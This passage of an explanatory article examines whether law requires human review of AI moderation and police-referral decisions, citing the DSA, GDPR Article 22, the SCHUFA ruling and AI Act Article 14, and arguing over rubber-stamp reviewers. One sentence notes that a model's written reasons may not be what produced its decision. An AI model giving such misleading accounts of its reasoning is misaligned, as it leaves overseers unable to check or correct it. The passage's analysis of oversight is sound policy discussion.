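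None of these rulings requires a company to employ reviewers. But if an employee views the file before reporting it, police can usually view it too without a warrant. The employee's viewing matters even more for new images, which have no hash to match. A classifier's score is a prediction about what a file contains, so a court that trusts hash matches might still not trust the score. Human viewing could therefore become more important to prosecutors as companies detect more material with AI models, even if the models are very accurate.

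### European rules

European law deals more directly with automated decisions, but it mostly requires a person after the decision and not before it.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms complain about removed content or suspended accounts. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule has applied since 17 February 2024, with an exemption for small firms. It covers services that spread users' content to the public, so it clearly applies to TikTok but probably not to a private conversation with a chatbot. The supervision requirement still allows a model to do most of the work on a complaint.

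Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, is broader. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. A police referral based on software alone could well be significant enough. A brief pause of a chatbot account probably isn't, though someone who relies on it for work might disagree.

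A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who follows the software's advice. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency made an automated decision when it produced a score, if the bank that received the score relied heavily on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to a model that recommends bans if a reviewer nearly always accepts its recommendations.

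Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 December 2027.

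Article 14 applies only to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as some tools for hiring, credit and policing. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, so a chatbot company's model reviewer would normally fall outside Article 14, even when its decisions affect whether the police hear about a threat.

### A signature or a judgement

Critics of these requirements argue that the person soon becomes a formality. Reviewers have to approve an automatic recommendation quickly in every case, and they learn that agreeing is the easiest way to get through the day. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had expertise that most reviewers lack. On this view, a mandatory reviewer can make things worse, because the company can call a decision human when nobody really thought about it.

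The critics are right about large queues. If 60 reviewers had to approve the model's recommendation on all 121,140 flags in the threat example, they would have 53 seconds for each, compared with almost 10 minutes if they read only the 11,140 cases the model passed to them. A law that required a signature on every decision would leave the same staff so little time per case that they might catch fewer threats.

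One argument for keeping a human reviewer is that someone has to answer for a decision that can lead to a raid or a death. A named person can explain the decision to a court, and knowing this may make them read more carefully or refuse to sign. Nobody can cross-examine a model in the same way, and its written reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision.

But holding a named person responsible is fair only if that person had the time, information and authority to decide differently. A contractor with 53 seconds and a target to meet would be easy to blame, unfairly, for a threshold that an executive chose. Blaming OpenAI's reviewers for Tumbler Ridge would be just as unfair if colleagues overruled them, as the lawsuits allege.

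The reply is much more convincing for referrals to police, because there are so few. OpenAI makes about 15 a week, so five full-time investigators could spend 10 hours on each. Several times that many investigators could also handle the close cases that don't lead to a referral. At that scale, a company can expect a named person to read the conversation properly and have the final say.

A company can also test whether human review is a formality by occasionally showing reviewers a wrong recommendation on a case with a known answer and counting how often they reject it. A low rate of disagreement on ordinary cases proves little, since the model may be right most of the time. If reviewers approve most of the planted mistakes, their review adds almost nothing to the model's decision.
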